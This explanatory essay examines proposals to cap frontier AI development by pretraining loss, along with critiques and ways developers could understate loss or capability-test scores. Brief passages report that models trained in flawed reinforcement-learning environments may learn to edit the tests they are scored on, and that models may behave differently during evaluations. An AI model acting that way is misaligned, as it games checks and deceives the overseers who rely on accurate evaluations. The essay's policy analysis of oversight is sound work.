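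Picking one token from a vocabulary like GPT-4's with no other information takes about 16 bits, according to Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. This corresponds to a loss of about 11. A model that used only the frequency of each token would have a loss of about 7.6. Today's best models have a loss below 1 on computer code.

Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has stayed useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Models eventually get nearly every question on a benchmark right, but they can still improve at predicting text. Kaplan calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and objects only to using it as the basis for a limit.

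### OpenAI's proposal

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, accepting that this gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. OpenAI had tracked the measure privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). The test text is code from OpenAI's own software, which the company keeps out of its training data. The table gives the main figures from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), with the perplexity calculated from each loss.

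| Point on OpenAI's curve | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 |

The steps are small, but OpenAI's loss had barely moved for years. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a note for the AI testing organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) estimate that it fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would have taken almost three years at the earlier rate but takes under five months at the recent one.

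Pachocki proposes that developers commit not to cross a common limit until they have reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One example is a successor to the current monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. The developers would then agree on the next limit. Pachocki argues for using loss because surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, however much of the development work AI does. The limits would also use "other measurements", which the proposal does not specify.

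Pachocki concedes four weaknesses, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list:

- Laboratories' figures are hard to compare.
- A loss figure has no direct link to a test that a developer could act on.
- Loss leaves out advances made outside pretraining.
- Nobody knows the floor, meaning the lowest loss a model could reach.

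### Why the figures don't compare

Each laboratory measures loss on its own code, so the same model may have a loss of 0.8 on one laboratory's code and 0.9 on another's. The laboratories also divide text into tokens differently. Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,200. If the first splits the passage into 1,300 tokens, its average loss per token is 0.92. If the second splits it into 1,700 shorter tokens, its average is 0.71. A rule that stops any model whose average loss falls below 0.8 would stop only the second.

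In reply to such criticism, OpenAI employees said laboratories could easily adjust for this. They are probably right, since a regulator could divide the total loss by the number of characters instead, and a neutral organisation could give everyone the same test text. Larsen and colleagues also think a shared dataset would be easy to arrange.

OpenAI's own curve may have similar problems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, that the chart may not correct for this, and that OpenAI admits the test text is small. Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's sudden acceleration could be an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

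### What loss catches that compute misses

A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz thinks loss is a much better basis for limits than compute because so much of the recent acceleration in AI comes from using compute more efficiently. A more efficient method can bring a model under a compute threshold, as happened with some frontier-advancing Claude models in 2026, but a loss limit would still cover the model because its loss would be unchanged.

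Limits on loss also avoid most of the disputes over how to count training compute. The regulator doesn't have to decide whether failed runs, a distillation teacher or 8-bit arithmetic should count, because it measures the result of pretraining instead of the work that went into it. Developers can also measure loss during pretraining, so a developer approaching a limit would know to stop, whereas a capability test of the finished model comes later.

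### Gains that don't show up in loss

Kaplan mainly objects that reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. The evidence comes from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The online explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes how the index estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, so a model tested on only some of the benchmarks can still get a score on the common scale.

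Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss because OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the pretrained model behind GPT-4o, according to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*. So for 18 months, OpenAI's improvements came from later training. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

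A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. Kaplan concludes that loss can show a model's minimum ability but not its maximum, so a model with a high loss may still be capable.

Outsiders can't check the scores. Anthropic's version of the index used about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, according to the companion page *Epoch AI*, and its scores aren't comparable with Epoch AI's public ones. But nobody disputes that o1 and o3 were far better than GPT-4o at mathematics and coding, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact scores.

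Research on open-weight models supports the same conclusion and estimates how much progress would continue under a loss limit. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured the loss of the pretrained models behind 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. After correcting for differences in tokens, Ivanov fitted a line that predicts each model's score on Epoch AI's public index from its loss and release date. For models with the same loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models of any loss improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of the progress (52%, with a range of 35% to 75%) would have continued under a fixed loss.

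Ivanov infers that a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of AI progress. Measuring loss on web text instead of code made little difference, which partly answers the worry that OpenAI's curve reflects a growing focus on code. Ivanov is unsure whether the result holds for the leading closed models. The result also comes from a period without a cap. Developers who could no longer improve pretrained models would presumably put more money into later training, so more than half of progress could continue.

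A limit based on pretraining loss would still become outdated as training improves, but more slowly than a compute threshold, because loss reflects improvements in pretraining methods. Neither measure reflects improvements in later training.

### Making a good model look worse

Kaplan's second objection is that a developer can get around a loss limit very easily, by adjusting the training set-or the format of the test to make its loss look higher without weakening the model. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) and 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) both summarise this objection.

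Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, give a deliberately silly example. A model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable and still have infinite loss, because it would give every word containing Z a probability of zero, and loss is the negative logarithm of probability.

A developer could raise the measured loss in a way that is harder to spot by training the model to treat one token as almost impossible, with a probability of one in ten billion. Each time that token appears in the test text, it adds about 23 to the total loss. If the model's true loss is 0.70 and the token makes up one in every 400 tokens, the average rises by almost 0.06, to 0.76. On OpenAI's scale, that would make a model in the range where Pachocki expects new transformative abilities look like one that already exists. Customers would notice little, because the model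 could write around the missing token.

An auditor could uncover this trick by briefly training the model on ordinary text and measuring its loss again. The hidden ability would return quickly, and the loss would fall. Larsen and colleagues think auditors should do this and also read the pretraining code and data.

Auditors would find some changes much harder to judge. A company might train its model to predict several tokens at once, or adopt longer tokens, for good engineering reasons. It could also save some of its code data for later training, which would raise the model's pretraining loss on a code test but might make the finished model only slightly worse. An auditor couldn't easily prove that the company made any of these changes to avoid the limit.

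People who agree that developers can game loss still disagree about how much this matters. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, expects that developers could easily raise loss while barely hurting the abilities they care about. Davidmanheim replies that most other plausible measures are easier to game, although a developer that knows the test data could sabotage its score on it. If so, an outside body should choose the test text and keep it secret, in this case to stop developers from lowering their scores rather than inflating them.

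### Pushing laboratories towards reinforcement learning

Kaplan expects that a cap on pretraining would also shift laboratories' spending toward smaller pretrained models with more reinforcement learning, which, according to the article, "may be a more dangerous path". Japan's weight rule produced the same kind of harmful response, in which firms comply by doing more of something that may worsen the problem.

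Developers run reinforcement learning in environments, each with tasks and a way of scoring them. If an environment rewards a model when its program passes tests that the model can edit, training may teach it to edit the tests. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan describes this evidence as preliminary and circumstantial, according to oaoage. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), with co-authors at OpenAI and Anthropic, introduces a way to calculate which training pressures make unwanted traits more common, and notes that most arguments on the subject are still qualitative. The warning is plausible, but nobody has shown that a model with more reinforcement learning is generally more dangerous than an equally capable one with more pretraining.

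Laboratories could also use the time under a cap to find better training methods. Larsen and colleagues call this unused progress an overhang. If the efficiency of training methods kept improving sixfold a year, methods would be about 2.4 times as efficient after a six-month pause, and the first training run afterwards could use all of that improvement at once. Someone could also steal the methods during the pause.

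### Whether to adopt it anyway

Larsen and colleagues still favour a loss limit if a reasonable third party judges compliance, which Pachocki's post doesn't provide for. They think a loss limit is harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case (a documented argument that a system is safe), because loss is at least a number. They also think gross cheating would probably come to light, and that developers could amend the standard as loopholes appeared. Even a temporary delay gives people more time to prepare, and overhangs affect almost every proposal for slowing AI down.

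But they rank it below other ways of slowing AI progress. They think today's pretrained models could plausibly become superhuman AI researchers with later training alone, in which case a cap on loss would come too late. They would favour the cap much more if the agreement also limited progress on pretraining methods.

Kaplan would keep sharing loss data but would also track a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The scheme could work alongside a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that laboratories wait a set number of days after training a frontier-advancing model before using it for AI research. Faisal reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks in late November because of concerns about AI improving itself.

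Two of Kaplan's three measures are themselves capability tests, with gaming problems of their own.

### Duties that depend on a test

Some companies' safety policies already base requirements on tested capabilities. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a developer with such a policy specifies in advance which capabilities would pose intolerable risk without enough safeguards, such as helping people with only basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The developer then tests its models for these capabilities. In one type of test, novices attempt a simulation of the main steps of a biological attack, some with the model's help and some without, and researchers compare the groups' success rates.

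A capability test score is about as close to the rule's target as an index can get. A developer that stays under the threshold by removing the dangerous ability, for instance by filtering its training data, has achieved the rule's purpose. But a developer can also leave the model unchanged and run a weaker test, and the more duties a low score lets it avoid, the stronger its incentive to do so.

Suppose a rule applies only if a trial shows a statistically significant benefit from the model, and that, say, 30% of novices succeed unaided and 50% succeed with the model. With 40 people in each group, the 20-point gap is a little under twice its standard error, so it isn't significant by the usual standard and the rule doesn't apply. With 160 in each group, the same gap is nearly four times its standard error, and the rule applies. A company that runs the smaller, cheaper trial therefore avoids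 the rule's duties. A drafter could prevent this by setting a minimum trial size, or by making the company show that the benefit is small instead of making the regulator show that it is large.

Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety research, has warned that rules triggered by a model's capabilities depend on accurate evaluations, and that evaluations are not on track to fill the role people expect of them. Models may also behave differently during a test than in ordinary use.

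### How much compute the test allows

A model's score depends heavily on how many tokens the tester lets it use. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute tested models with increasing token limits. About 8% of its narrow cybersecurity tasks went unsolved until the models could use at least 10 million tokens each. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%.

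Across 289 software and cybersecurity tasks, the least compute any model needed rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, although with a lot of variation. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the hardest tasks first. In one simulated network attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens.

AISI also estimated a "time horizon" for each model on its cybersecurity tasks, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best recent models, the horizon was about 2 hours with a 2.5-million-token limit and about 14 hours with a 50-million-token limit. If a law imposed duties on models with a horizon of 8 hours or more, the tester's choice of token limit would determine whether these models were covered.

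The lower limit saves a developer little money. At an assumed price of $2 per million tokens, a 50-million-token attempt costs at most $100. A suite of 100 tasks with ten attempts at each would cost up to $100,000, compared with $5,000 at the lower limit. For a company that spends millions of dollars training a model, the cheaper test is hard to justify if the result decides its legal duties.

The token limit also affects how quickly a test goes out of date. Newer models get more out of extra tokens than older ones, and AISI found that the best models' horizon grew about 60% faster with a limit of 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million. A regulator that kept the smaller limit would underestimate the rate of progress. As tokens get cheaper, ordinary users will also be able to afford longer attempts than the official test allows.

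AISI recommends testing at several limits and reporting the whole curve. If the score is still rising when the test ends, it is only a lower bound. A rule could therefore count a score below the threshold only if the curve has flattened, and cap spending so that testing can end. This would also partly close the gap that inference leaves in compute thresholds. It won't help in every subject. On a set of medical questions, every model's score levelled off within the usual limit, probably because a model often can't check medical advice the way it can check a program by running it.

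### Who runs the test

The developer is best placed to get a high score from its own model, but it also has the most to lose from one. It knows which tools and instructions work best, and it can undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. If it doesn't, a model that could explain how to make a weapon may score zero. Without supervision, a developer could choose the tools, token limit and number of attempts that give the lowest score it can defend.

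For some abilities, market pressure gives companies the opposite incentive. They advertise high scores in coding and mathematics, much as chipmakers advertise fast chips, so a regulator could refuse to accept an official score lower than the advertised one. The 2022 US chip rules used chipmakers' brochures in this way. But few customers want help with biological weapons, so companies don't advertise scores for the abilities that matter most.

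An outside tester doesn't have the developer's incentive, but it may not have enough access to the model. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a 2024 post about that model's release, argued that AISI seemed to have had only shallow access. The post warned that users, with much more time and later techniques, might find dangerous abilities that such a tester missed. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside groups turn its safety filters down or off. A tester limited to the customer interface will tend to underestimate the model, and the developer benefits from the low score without being dishonest.

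French companies clustered just below the 50-employee threshold mainly in headcounts that nobody checked. A capability score from an unsupervised test is easier to understate than a headcount, because a developer can choose a low token limit without breaking any rule unless the law specifies the limit.

### Evaluators inside the laboratory

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access to systems, processes and data comparable to that of Anthropic's internal risk teams. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents, and monitor figures such as how much AI research is done by AI. Apollo Research has announced a pilot of embedded evaluations with OpenAI.

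Such access would make most of the tricks described above harder. An embedded evaluator could run the model without refusals, compare the official score with the scores the company's own researchers get, and ask why the official test allowed fewer tokens. It could also inspect the data and code behind a loss figure to do the auditing that Larsen and colleagues want. And it could test models the company uses internally and never releases.

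The arrangement also has limits. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to disclose that Anthropic had redacted the report. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

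Anthropic's reason is serious, because publishing methods that speed up AI research would work against any effort to slow it down. Still, readers have to trust METR's judgement. A regulator with a duty of confidentiality could read the full version and decide whether the evidence supports the conclusion. Such access matters more if the conclusion triggers legal duties, because a company would then have a stronger motive to remove awkward evidence.

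Embedded evaluators currently depend on the labs for their access. A lab that disliked an assessment could give the next evaluator less access, so evaluators may hesitate to press for more. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei's proposed principles for legislation include evaluators with employee-like access. If a law guaranteed that access, a lab could no longer choose its evaluator based on how much they are likely to find.
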